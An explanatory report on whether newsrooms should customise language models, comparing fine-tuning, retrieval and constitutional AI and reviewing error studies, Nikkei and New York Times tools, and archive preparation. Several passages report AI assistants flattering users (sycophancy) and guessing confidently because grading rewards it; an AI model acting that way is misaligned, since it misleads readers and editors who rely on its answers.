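# Customised language models for news reporting: fine-tuning and constitutional AI against misinformation

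## The proposal and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Journalists use LLMs to write headlines, translate, transcribe and work through large numbers of documents. The simplest option is a general model, which is an LLM used as its maker supplies it, with no further training by the news organisation. Some researchers and broadcasters think newsrooms should instead have a customised model, which is an LLM adapted to one organisation or trade through training, retrieval of chosen documents or instructions. They hope this will reduce false statements in the news and so increase readers' trust.

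Before LLMs, automated journalism mostly used templates. A program took structured data, such as company earnings or match scores, and inserted the figures into sentences that people had written in advance. Davis and Attard, in *Synthetic Media and News Integrity*, trace this practice back nearly two decades, and CNTI (2025) traces newsroom automation more broadly back more than 50 years. A template prints a wrong figure if the data are wrong, but unlike an LLM, it cannot make up a quotation.

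### The case for customising

Sophia Cheng proposed customised language models for news reporting in "When Journalism Meets AI: Risk or Opportunity?", a twelve-page paper in the journal *Digital Government: Research and Practice*. It was published in March 2025 in a special issue of commentaries on generative AI. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so its ratings of different methods are judgements, not measurements.

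OwnYourAI, a company that sells customised AI, summarises the paper in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which lists three complaints about general models. They hallucinate, producing false statements that sound factual. The summary's example is a lawyer who relied on a court case that ChatGPT had made up, and whom the court then sanctioned. The models' training data also go out of date, which is a serious defect in news reporting, and the models favour the user's satisfaction over the truth. According to the summary, Cheng's remedy is to adapt the models to the journalistic principles of truthfulness, accuracy and objectivity. Truthfulness calls for fact-checking and open disclosure of sources, accuracy for precision and constant updating, and objectivity for impartiality and a plain statement of any affiliation.

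The complaint about stale training data is much weaker than it was, because the big commercial assistants can now search the web before they answer. Invention and flattery have been more persistent problems. In June and July 2025, participants from 22 public service media organisations evaluated more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news. The resulting toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) has separate headings for sycophancy (bending an answer to suit the user's phrasing), over-confident tone and unverifiable claims about sourcing. This list establishes that the failures occur, but not how often. Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards* had earlier found that none of the most common tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, could reliably cite and quote their sources, and that they often made up authors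 and titles.

OwnYourAI gives 58% as the "current" truthfulness of LLMs on news benchmarks, but the figure is out of date and doesn't come from a test of news, so it doesn't support the case for customising. The benchmark it names, TruthfulQA, consists of 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Its makers reported the 58% score in 2021 for the best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, when people scored 94%. A newsroom can't tell from that score how a model would perform today, and a fresh score on the same test wouldn't help much either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* argues that the benchmarks AI companies use rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, so editors cannot tell from them which model suits their work.

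Objectivity is the most awkward of the three principles. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) notes, in a review of the older literature, that many journalists treat it as an ideal to strive for while accepting that nobody fully attains it. Choosing a story and ranking it above another are already subjective decisions. Textbooks and newsrooms can, however, teach journalists to look objective on the page by citing sources systematically, writing impersonal sentences, using neutral vocabulary and avoiding figures of speech. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called this a "strategic ritual" in 1972. A model trained on news articles should learn these techniques easily because they are visible in the articles. Earlier decisions, such as which story to cover and whose account to lead with, are much harder to infer from the text.

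Another motive for customising is concern about what these models are for and who gets to make them. Someone with this concern could want a customised model even if general models made no mistakes. Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) address these questions in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, for which they worked with people in journalism on the design of a journalist-led LLM. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), which reviews how authority shifts when AI enters the newsroom, belongs to the same line of thought.

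### How an LLM learns and what can change it

Training starts with text cut into small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and starts again.

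No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of errors in newsroom uses of LLMs, attributes hallucination to this lack of grounding, since the model produces text that follows common patterns without understanding what is true. Borchardt, writing for the European Economic and Social Committee, draws a sharper contrast, saying that journalism is about facts while generative AI calculates probabilities. This slightly overstates the difference, because a model must absorb many facts to predict text well, and most of what a good one writes is correct. The problem for an editor is that the model's prose reads just as smoothly when it lacks the facts.

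Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For a newsroom, the input might be a reporter's notes and the output the story that the paper published. The model still learns by prediction, as in its original training, but from a much smaller and more selective body of text. This adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to write as the examples do, but doesn't give it a searchable store of documents. Because adjusting all the weights takes substantial computing resources, many people use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. To fine-tune a model on its own machines, a newsroom needs an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker has published so that others can run it and train it further.

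A model can also be trained on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Makers of general models already do this before release, and it may partly explain the flattery, since people often like answers that agree with them. AI feedback replaces the human judges with a model. In constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises, revises and ranks outputs during training according to a written list of principles, called the constitution. A newsroom would usually draw its constitution from its editorial standards. One principle might be to prefer the answer that attributes each claim to a named source. The model would revise its drafts to follow that principle, then use it to choose the better of two answers. Preference optimisation trains the model on such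 pairs, making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) describes a retrieval system for investigative reporters. It runs small models on local machines, so that sensitive files need not leave the building, and it keeps a chain of citations from every claim to a source document.

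A reporter can follow such a chain to check the output. This check is still necessary because, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* warns, a model given the right documents may make confident claims that go beyond them. An unsupported claim is a statement in the output that the source material does not bear out, whether or not it is true. For example, if a document records only that a minister met a donor, and the model writes that they met to discuss a contract, the newsroom has no grounds for printing that claim, even if they did discuss one.

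### Five methods compared

Cheng's comparison, as OwnYourAI reproduces it, covers five ways of getting a model to behave more like a journalist. Prompting, which means writing better instructions, is the cheap option and requires no initial data or technical knowledge. But a prompt can hold only so much material, the model doesn't retain all of it, and the output still contains hallucinations and incorrect data. Space is much less of a limit now, since current models accept far longer prompts than those of a few years ago, but hallucination remains a problem.

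The paper describes fine-tuning more favourably than the other methods. According to the paper, fine-tuning works with any amount of data, teaches the model new information and corrects its errors, and using a smaller model can keep the cost down. The drawbacks are a high initial computing cost, the need for technical skill and a long training time. The claim about learning new information is doubtful, because fine-tuning adjusts probabilities, and a model can pick up an archive's style much more readily than its contents.

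The comparison lists the advantages of embedding with retrieval as up-to-date news, sensitivity to the context in which words appear and less data to process. The disadvantages are an extra search for every question and more infrastructure to maintain. Chen and Yu are more positive about the economics in *A New Chapter in Smart Governance*, where they judge that retrieval takes far less time, computing power and money than further pre-training or fine-tuning. They discuss enquiries about government services, which an official document can normally answer. Breaking news is harder because a document containing the answer may not exist yet.

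In Cheng's comparison, human feedback helps the model interpret prompts and brings it closer to human common sense and ethics, but the labour is expensive and the training is slow. Constitutional AI is flexible because an organisation can update its policies by rewriting the list of principles. Its drawbacks are the extra cost of training another model and slightly slower answers, because the system has to call a model several times.

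The last drawback, slower answers, doesn't fit constitutional AI as Anthropic introduced it, because the criticism and revision happen during training and the finished model answers in a single pass. Slower answers would make more sense if a second model checked each output against the principles. The advertised flexibility also fits that arrangement better, since a new rule could take effect as soon as an editor typed it in, whereas a trained model would need more training. Both arrangements are reasonable, but they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways, and the comparison uses one name for both. In this report, "constitutional AI" means the training method.

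The comparison also lists the principles each method serves. It assigns prompting, fine-tuning and embedding to truth and accuracy, and human feedback and constitutional AI to objectivity alone, although elsewhere OwnYourAI says that constitutional AI will ensure truthfulness as well. The narrower claim is more believable, because a list of principles contains no facts about current events. A model that checks a draft against such a list can detect that a claim has no attribution or that only one side of a dispute is represented, but it needs documents or a witness to determine whether a mayor resigned on Tuesday.

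The methods can be used together, and OwnYourAI's flow chart shows them as layers, starting with a pretrained model, then fine-tuning it, adding embedding and retrieval, and finishing with constitutional AI. This makes sense as engineering, but it also makes the proposal harder to test. If a model with all the layers makes fewer mistakes, somebody still has to find out which layer reduced them and whether the cheapest one would have been enough.

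### Two senses of "against misinformation"

Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Many researchers call the deliberate kind disinformation. People who want customised models "against misinformation" can mean either of two different jobs.

A customised model can do two jobs against misinformation. One is to reduce the errors that the model itself introduces into a newsroom's output, such as a made-up quotation, a wrong date or an unsupported claim in a summary. An editor can look for these by comparing the output with the source material. The other is to correct false claims that other people spread. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (2024) concerns the second job, and its title is its thesis. Community Notes is the scheme on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate corrections to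 misleading posts. For this job the model needs evidence from outside the post, and the correction has to persuade readers.

Success at one job is poor evidence of success at the other. A model that accurately summarises a company's press release makes no unsupported claim, but if the press release is false, the summary helps to spread misinformation. A model that is good at refuting rumours about vaccines might still make mistakes when summarising the minutes of a council meeting.

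Reader trust does not necessarily follow from either. Koloff (2025), a standards editor at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation who studied the question on a fellowship at the Reuters Institute, treats generative AI as arriving when trust in the news media is already fragile, having declined for other reasons. According to *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, many readers respond badly to any use of AI tools and report less trust in stories that involve them. If that is right, a newsroom that reduced its errors with a customised model could lose some of its readers' trust by disclosing how it did so.

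## Deciding whether a newsroom needs its own model

Before customising a model, a newsroom needs to know what goes wrong when its reporters use a general one. Switching to a different product fixes some errors and is much cheaper than training a model. Other errors occur in every product that researchers have tested, and the right remedy for them depends on their cause.

### How general models fail on news work

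*Not Wrong, But Untrue*, by Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, comes closest to how reporters use these tools. The researchers collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to the details of testimony in particular court cases. They put these to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that retrieves and cites passages from the user's own documents. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents available, but ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so it gave 10 answers while the other two gave 15 each.

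One of the researchers then checked the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40 contained at least one hallucination: six of Gemini's (40%), four of ChatGPT's (40%) and two of NotebookLM's (13%). (The results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but the paper's other totals only add up with the counts given here.) The errors came in clusters, with Gemini's faulty answers averaging four each. Half of the errors were clearly false but plausible, and another 14% were worse. ChatGPT, for example, presented the TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention.

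The tools made up several quotations but rarely got names or numbers wrong. Most of their errors were overstatements. They described a document as meant for a general audience when nothing in it supported that, or they dropped the attribution, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing was presented as fact about TikTok. An editor who checks only names, dates and figures will miss these errors.

The study is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how common they are. It covers one topic, one person did the coding, and the models date from the summer of 2025. If the three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would lead by at least this much by chance about 7% of the time.

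The BBC ran a larger test of a different situation, in which members of the public ask consumer assistants about the news. In December 2024, it opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers and found significant issues in 51%. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

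*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and EBU, extended the test to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025, with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source does not have). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

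Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. A newsroom that disliked Gemini's sourcing in 2025 could therefore have fixed much of the problem by changing assistants, but it would still have had about as many factual errors.

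Many of the factual errors were out-of-date information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also cited a 2006 BBC article in an answer about bird flu to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and reworded a third in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

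The rates also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters added.

The instruction to favour one broadcaster may have inflated the sourcing figures, because an assistant trying to follow it may credit the broadcaster with claims from other sources. But the instruction also makes the test more relevant to a newsroom that wants answers from its own archive.

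Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison is rough because one round had 362 answers and the other 237, and the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. The weaker free versions would, if anything, have hidden some of the improvement. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

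The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so newer evidence has to come from elsewhere. Much of it concerns the American midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics, such as deadlines and voting days, were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

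The same project found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two projects used different questions, products and grading methods, and their results differ sevenfold, so a newsroom would be unwise to use either figure as an estimate of its own error rate.

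General models may already be fairly good at challenging false claims that other people spread, even though they still introduce errors of their own. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Their weaknesses included outdated facts and missing caveats, such as presenting a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the UK. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots handled 30 questions based on propaganda better than four search engines did.

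None of the products is best at everything. Gemini did worst in the European test and Claude in the voting test, while NotebookLM did better than Gemini with the TikTok documents, although Google makes both. Before a newsroom considers training its own model, it has to compare products on the jobs it means to hand over, and should include at least one tool that cites passages.

### Which remedy fits which failure

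An assistant that names a dead pope as the current one lacks the current fact or has failed to use it, and the usual advice is to supply the fact through retrieval. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with further training on the relevant text, testing three small open-weight models on events that happened after their original training. Mistral 7B, one of the three, answered about 48% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at first and about 88% with retrieval. Further training raised its score to only about 50%, or 59% when the training text repeated each fact in many different wordings.

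Those were small models, and the researchers trained them on plain text rather than the pairs of inputs and outputs used in supervised fine-tuning. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold for their own models, partly with recent news. On questions that differed from those in the training data, the models averaged 37% correct for new facts and 19% for facts that had changed, such as revised medical guidelines. The lower figure is especially discouraging for a newsroom, since so much of the news consists of changes to what was true last week. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model invent facts more often.

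The two methods can still work together. Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024), in *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, found that in a test on agriculture, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about six percentage points and retrieval added another five. Farming advice changes slowly, though, so what a model learned last year is more useful there than in political reporting. All of these models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the general finding that training was a poor way to teach them about recent events.

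Retrieval is only as good as the documents it finds. The assistants in the BBC and EBU test had sources to cite, but they misreported some and relied on others that were years out of date. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides, found that the chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites, which seemed to be partly AI-generated. A newsroom can avoid those sites by limiting the search to its own archive, but the 2006 bird flu problem remains, because an archive is mostly old articles that were correct when they appeared. The search therefore needs to account for dates and corrections.

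The archive also needs a record of what kind of document each item is. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the model quoted one of the broadcaster's satirical segments as if it were reporting. Dealing with that is more a librarian's job than a machine-learning engineer's, since a newsroom can label satire in the archive or leave it out of the search.

When a model writes in the wrong style, the usual proposal is to fine-tune it on the newsroom's published stories. This is reasonable, since a model learns from examples and an archive holds thousands of examples of house style, but the case for it rests more on argument than on tests. A newsroom can also put its stylebook and a few sample stories into the prompt, which costs almost nothing to try. A fair test would compare a fine-tuned model with a general one given that prompt, and have editors judge the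 drafts without knowing which model wrote them. The error studies don't help with this because they measured whether answers were right, not whether they sounded like a particular paper.

Overstated claims are the hardest failure to match to a remedy. Retrieval alone doesn't prevent them, since all three tools in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* had the documents and still overstated claims. The paper recommends tools that force the model to cite a passage for every claim. NotebookLM's lower error rate is some support for that but not proof, because NotebookLM differed from the other tools in more than its citations.

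Training on feedback is another candidate. BBC and EBU cite an explanation by OpenAI researchers, who think that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score from guessing becomes

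$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model does better to stay silent unless it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A newsroom could train a model on a rule like this to make it admit gaps in its answers more often, but that wouldn't necessarily improve attribution. If the senator's opinion about TikTok is true, a grader that only checks facts would reward the model for stating it as fact. The feedback would have to penalise a missing "the senator said" separately. Neither *Not Wrong, But Untrue* nor the BBC and EBU study compared a model before and after training, so they offer no evidence that feedback would work. A reporter or a second model can check claims against their sources without any model training, so it makes sense to try that first.

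### Retrieval at Nikkei and The New York Times

The Japanese business publisher Nikkei built its own model to find articles for its chatbot, Ask! NIKKEI, but uses an outside LLM to write the answers. Reuters Institute's *What Nikkei learnt from building its own Japanese AI chatbot* is an interview with Yosuke Suzuki, the engineering manager. When a subscriber asks a question, Nikkei's model searches the company's articles, typically those from the last 18 months. The system puts the articles it finds into a prompt and instructs the outside LLM to use nothing else. Nikkei has switched LLMs as cheaper and better ones appeared. It built the search model because it found few good ones for Japanese, and its main engineer had to redo the work three or four times.

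If the search finds no related article, the chatbot gives no answer. This is a useful safeguard, given how rarely the assistants in the European test refused to answer. But if the search returns an article on roughly the right subject, the LLM can still overstate what the article reports, and Suzuki gives no error rate.

Nikkei also excludes interviews, because its lawyers decided that it shares the copyright with the interviewee. It trained another model to sort articles by whether it owns them. Excluding interviews must be a real loss for a business publisher, since an interview with a chief executive is often the best source on a company's plans.

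The New York Times offers a more elaborate example, which its staff have described in much more detail. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) explains the system the Times built to search them. A reporter types a question in ordinary English. An LLM turns it into queries in SQL, the standard database language, and the system runs them on the released files, the Times's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The LLM then puts the results into a report with citations. A reporter who enters only a name gets what the files contain about that person and what journalists have already published.

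This differs from the embedding search that many retrieval systems use. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the queries look for the person's name and its variants as strings of letters, so anyone who reads SQL can see exactly what the system looked for. But the search may miss a page on which the scanning software garbled the name.

The government had released many pages more than once, so the team also needed a way to recognise duplicates. Its method, Diff, represents each page as a list of 449 numbers. Of these, 384 encode the meaning of the text, 64 encode the pattern of light and dark on the page, and one is a constant that keeps blank pages from breaking the calculation. For two pages that both have text and a visible pattern, the similarity score is

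$$s = \frac{s_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{vis}} + 1}{3}$$

where the two terms measure how alike the texts and the images are. Diff flags a pair as duplicates when the score reaches 0.92. Two pages with identical text therefore need a visual similarity of at least 0.76.

To check the method, an annotator labelled 400 pairs of pages. After weighting the sample to match the whole collection, the team estimated that Diff caught 86% of the true duplicates, but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were true duplicates. With a stricter threshold of 0.97, 64% of the flagged pairs would have been true duplicates, but Diff would have caught only 26% of the duplicates. The Times chose to catch as many repeats as possible so that reporters would see mostly new material. This looks riskier than the paper suggests, because the printed query leaves out the pages that Diff flagged. Some of the false matches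 were copies of the same page with different redactions, and a reporter may need to see both because text hidden in one can be visible in the other.

Between February 9 and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the Engine roughly 4,500 questions. The team counts about 60 targeted reports, at least 20 of which contributed to published articles. The team told reporters not to trust any statistical claim from the system and to check every finding against the original document. The paper gives no error rate for the Engine's answers, so it offers evidence only that the Engine is useful to reporters who check them, and that evidence comes from the people who built the system.

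In late July the Times launched News Agent, an internal tool that includes this kind of document search. Reporters use it to search the paper's 175-year archive, check copy against the stylebook, draft requests for government records and analyse large sets of documents, according to *New York Times combines newsroom AI agents in News Agent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). News Agent does not write stories. Journalists must complete training in legal standards before using it, and they can build their own agents within it.

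The Times hasn't disclosed which models power News Agent, so a fine-tuned one could be among them, but nothing in the published design of the Epstein system depends on one. The staff did build a custom model to find photographs inside the PDF pages, but the customisation reporters notice is in the databases, the instructions and the comparison with earlier coverage. A general model with the stylebook in its prompt could even do the stylebook check, though that sounds like a natural job for fine-tuning.

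### What an own model would add

Retrieval can do much of what a newsroom needs, so a newsroom should have a more specific reason to train its own LLM. House style is one, if a good prompt isn't enough. The other common reasons are control of data, cost at scale and independence from vendors.

Control and independence are really reasons to care about where a model runs. One person Tseng and colleagues interviewed described a policy against sharing information with commercial models, for fear that the organisation's copyrighted work would be used to train them. A newsroom can meet that concern by running an unmodified open-weight model on its own machines. Nikkei leaves the writing to outside LLMs but remains independent enough to switch vendors whenever a better one appears. Fine-tuning one vendor's hosted model ties a newsroom more closely to that vendor.

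Cost depends on volume. Suppose a newsroom pays a fixed amount *F* each month for machines and the staff to look after them, plus a small running cost *c* for each job, while a vendor charges *p* per job. Its own model becomes cheaper once the number of jobs a month exceeds

$$\frac{F}{p - c}$$

If the fixed cost is $6,000 a month and the vendor charges two cents more per job than the newsroom's running cost, the newsroom needs 300,000 jobs a month to break even, or about 10,000 a day. A news agency that tags and translates every item might reach that volume, but a regional paper that wants help with headlines won't. This calculation leaves out the cost of preparing training examples, and vendors' prices may fall after the newsroom has bought its machines.

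The main argument against a newsroom having its own model is that somebody has to maintain it while general models keep improving. The standard example is BloombergGPT, an LLM with 50 billion weights that the financial news and data company Bloomberg trained from scratch and described in March 2023. Roughly half of the training text came from Bloomberg's collection of financial documents, which few competitors could match. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

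OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) soon compared it with BloombergGPT. GPT-4, a general model that they did not fine-tune for finance, scored higher on most of the tasks for which they had BloombergGPT's scores. On questions that required arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%.

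Financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT. The comparison doesn't show how the model would have done without it, and OpenAI was putting far more into general ability than Bloomberg could. But the case shows how quickly a specialised model can lose its lead, even when its developer has more money and better data than almost any newsroom. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, for one, decided against training a model from scratch.

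Fine-tuning is less exposed to this risk. When a better open-weight model comes out, a newsroom can repeat its fine-tuning on it for a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. To do so, it must have kept its training examples, along with test cases to check whether the new version is an improvement. The examples and test cases will still be useful after the model is replaced, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on them.

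A newsroom without suitable machines can pay a vendor to fine-tune and host a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both sold this service for some of their own models, and Amazon sold it for models from several companies. The newest models often couldn't be fine-tuned. Amazon's customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, for example, a small model from March 2024, but not the stronger Claude models that followed it. Vendors also retire old models, and the newsroom can lose its fine-tuned version when they do. Before preparing any training examples, a newsroom should find out which models the vendor will currently fine-tune, how long it promises to keep them running, and whether a newer general model already performs better.

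### A model that newsrooms own together

Many small newsrooms could not afford even the cheaper options on their own, which is one reason to consider sharing. Tseng and colleagues had planned to build a working demonstration of a journalist-led LLM, but decided that they first needed to understand the industry better. They interviewed 20 people from news organisations and the nonprofits that support them, including reporters, editors, executives and labour organisers. They showed each participant an invitation to join an imaginary organisation, the Newsroom Tooling Alliance, and encouraged them to be frank about its problems.

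Much of the support for the idea came from bad experiences with technology companies. One participant recalled that Facebook had sent newsrooms a lot of free traffic, then suddenly changed direction, and thought that OpenAI could do the same. The same person's organisation was using OpenAI's money and accounts while trying not to let its journalists become dependent on them. Others doubted that any alternative could match the commercial tools, or that anyone would pay for one.

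Competition was an obstacle too. Small newsrooms stood to gain most from sharing, while people at larger ones said everyone was trying to work out AI before their rivals did. Participants saw value in pooling archives but wanted to withhold investigative material. They disagreed about what the model should be for and wondered whether a large publisher should get more votes than a small one. One asked whether the alliance could pay as much for a newsroom's data as OpenAI would. Another, at a unionised newsroom, warned that joining could set workers against each other because the terms might interfere with contract negotiations. Reporters also feared for their jobs, even when the proposed use was as routine as writing up sports scores.

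The interviews led to a design for a cooperative. Members contribute work under a common agreement and decide what to hold back. Its data scientists fine-tune the most transparent open LLM they can find, and members vote on how the model is used. Members also audit the model's output. For automated sports reports, for example, they would check whether the scores were right and whether the model described women athletes in terms as empowering as those it used for men. Members pay for the tools at cost and receive a share of any revenue based on the amount and quality of their contributions. They can still make deals with AI companies.

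Some of these terms may be hard to combine. Paying by contribution gives small newsrooms the least money, although their survival was one of the main reasons participants gave for cooperating. Letting newsrooms make other deals removes a reason not to join, but it also lets an AI company buy the best archives directly from their owners.

The alliance would trace where each document came from so that members could exercise their right to withdraw their work from the pool, but deleting a document doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The data scientists would have to retrain the model without it. A shared retrieval system would handle withdrawals much better, because a document removed from the index immediately stops appearing in new searches. Members would still have to agree on votes, money and uses. Tseng and colleagues had no prototype to show their participants,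 and they leave open whether a journalist-controlled model would do better than a commercial one on the tasks journalists care about.

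## Fine-tuning a model on a news archive

Newsrooms that fine-tune a model usually want to use their own archive, which may hold many thousands of finished stories. Preparing those stories is most of the work. The training itself follows a simple formula and can be cheap with LoRA.

### Preparing the archive

The first step is to settle rights, because they are hard to sort out after training. In the Mímir project, the National Library of Norway and two universities trained models on Norwegian text to find out how much copyrighted books and newspapers helped. They planned to publish the models trained without the protected collection, and believed they had permission for all the text used to train them. But *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that once some rights holders saw the results, they demanded that the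 agreements be reinterpreted. The project had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text and train replacement models. A newsroom that licenses material should therefore get terms that explicitly cover training, internal use and any later release of the model.

A newsroom may not own everything in its archive. It may have had permission to publish agency reports and freelance work, but not to train a model on them. Nikkei keeps interviews out of its chatbot for a similar reason.

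The next step is to remove text that would teach the model the wrong thing. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) describe doing this for the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, starting with 21.7 million articles from 1991 to 2026. They stripped out links, advertisements and bylines, and dropped republished press releases, birthday greetings and obituaries. The largest category they discarded was articles that software had written from templates, typically about sports results, property sales and the weather.

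The researchers then looked for duplicates, since Bonnier's titles often publish one another's stories. A program found pairs of articles with similar wording and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. If the number of edits was less than a fifth of the text's length, they treated the articles as duplicates. They kept only the longest article in each group, which left 14.6 million articles.

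Wire copies need the same treatment. If 40 local papers ran the same agency report, the model would train on it 40 times and learn the agency's style instead of the newsroom's. A copy left among the test stories would also make the model look better than it is.

Keeping the longest version of a story may preserve errors, because a story gets shorter when an editor deletes a false paragraph. Borggren and colleagues describe no step for published corrections, so a newsroom would have to design its own. It could match each correction to every copy of the story, correct the text and drop any story it can't repair. It should then remove the correction notices from the training text, or the model may learn to add such notices to its own drafts.

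Each story should also keep its date. "The prime minister" meant different people in 1995 and 2025, and a model trained on undated stories from both years has little evidence of which one is current. Borggren and colleagues ran into this problem with old quizzes and tried to drop questions whose answers change, such as how many prime ministers the United Kingdom has had. A newsroom can't drop every story containing facts that change, but it can include the publication date in each input.

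An archive supplies some of the pairs for supervised fine-tuning almost automatically. The input can be the body of an article, and the output can be its headline or the summary an editor wrote. Question-and-answer pairs take more work because somebody has to write them. Pairs that go from source material to story are the hardest to build, since archives rarely keep reporters' notes. A newsroom may be able to recover the press release or court judgment behind a story, but the reporter probably used other sources too.

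Finally, the newsroom should set aside its most recent stories for testing, because the finished model will have to deal with events that aren't in its training data. Borggren and colleagues took their test articles from 2022 onwards and removed those articles from the training data. But the training data still ran to 2026, so it may have included other reports of the same events. A stricter method is to pick a date, train only on stories from before it and test only on stories from after it. The date also needs to fall after the original model's training data ends, which can be hard to establish if the maker hasn't disclosed that data.

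### How the training works

During fine-tuning, the model receives an input *x* and predicts the desired output one piece of text at a time. The training program measures how badly it did with a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights that training can change, *T* is the number of pieces in the output, *y*ₜ is the piece at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct piece and adds up the results. If the model gives the three pieces of an output probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. If training raises the second probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61.

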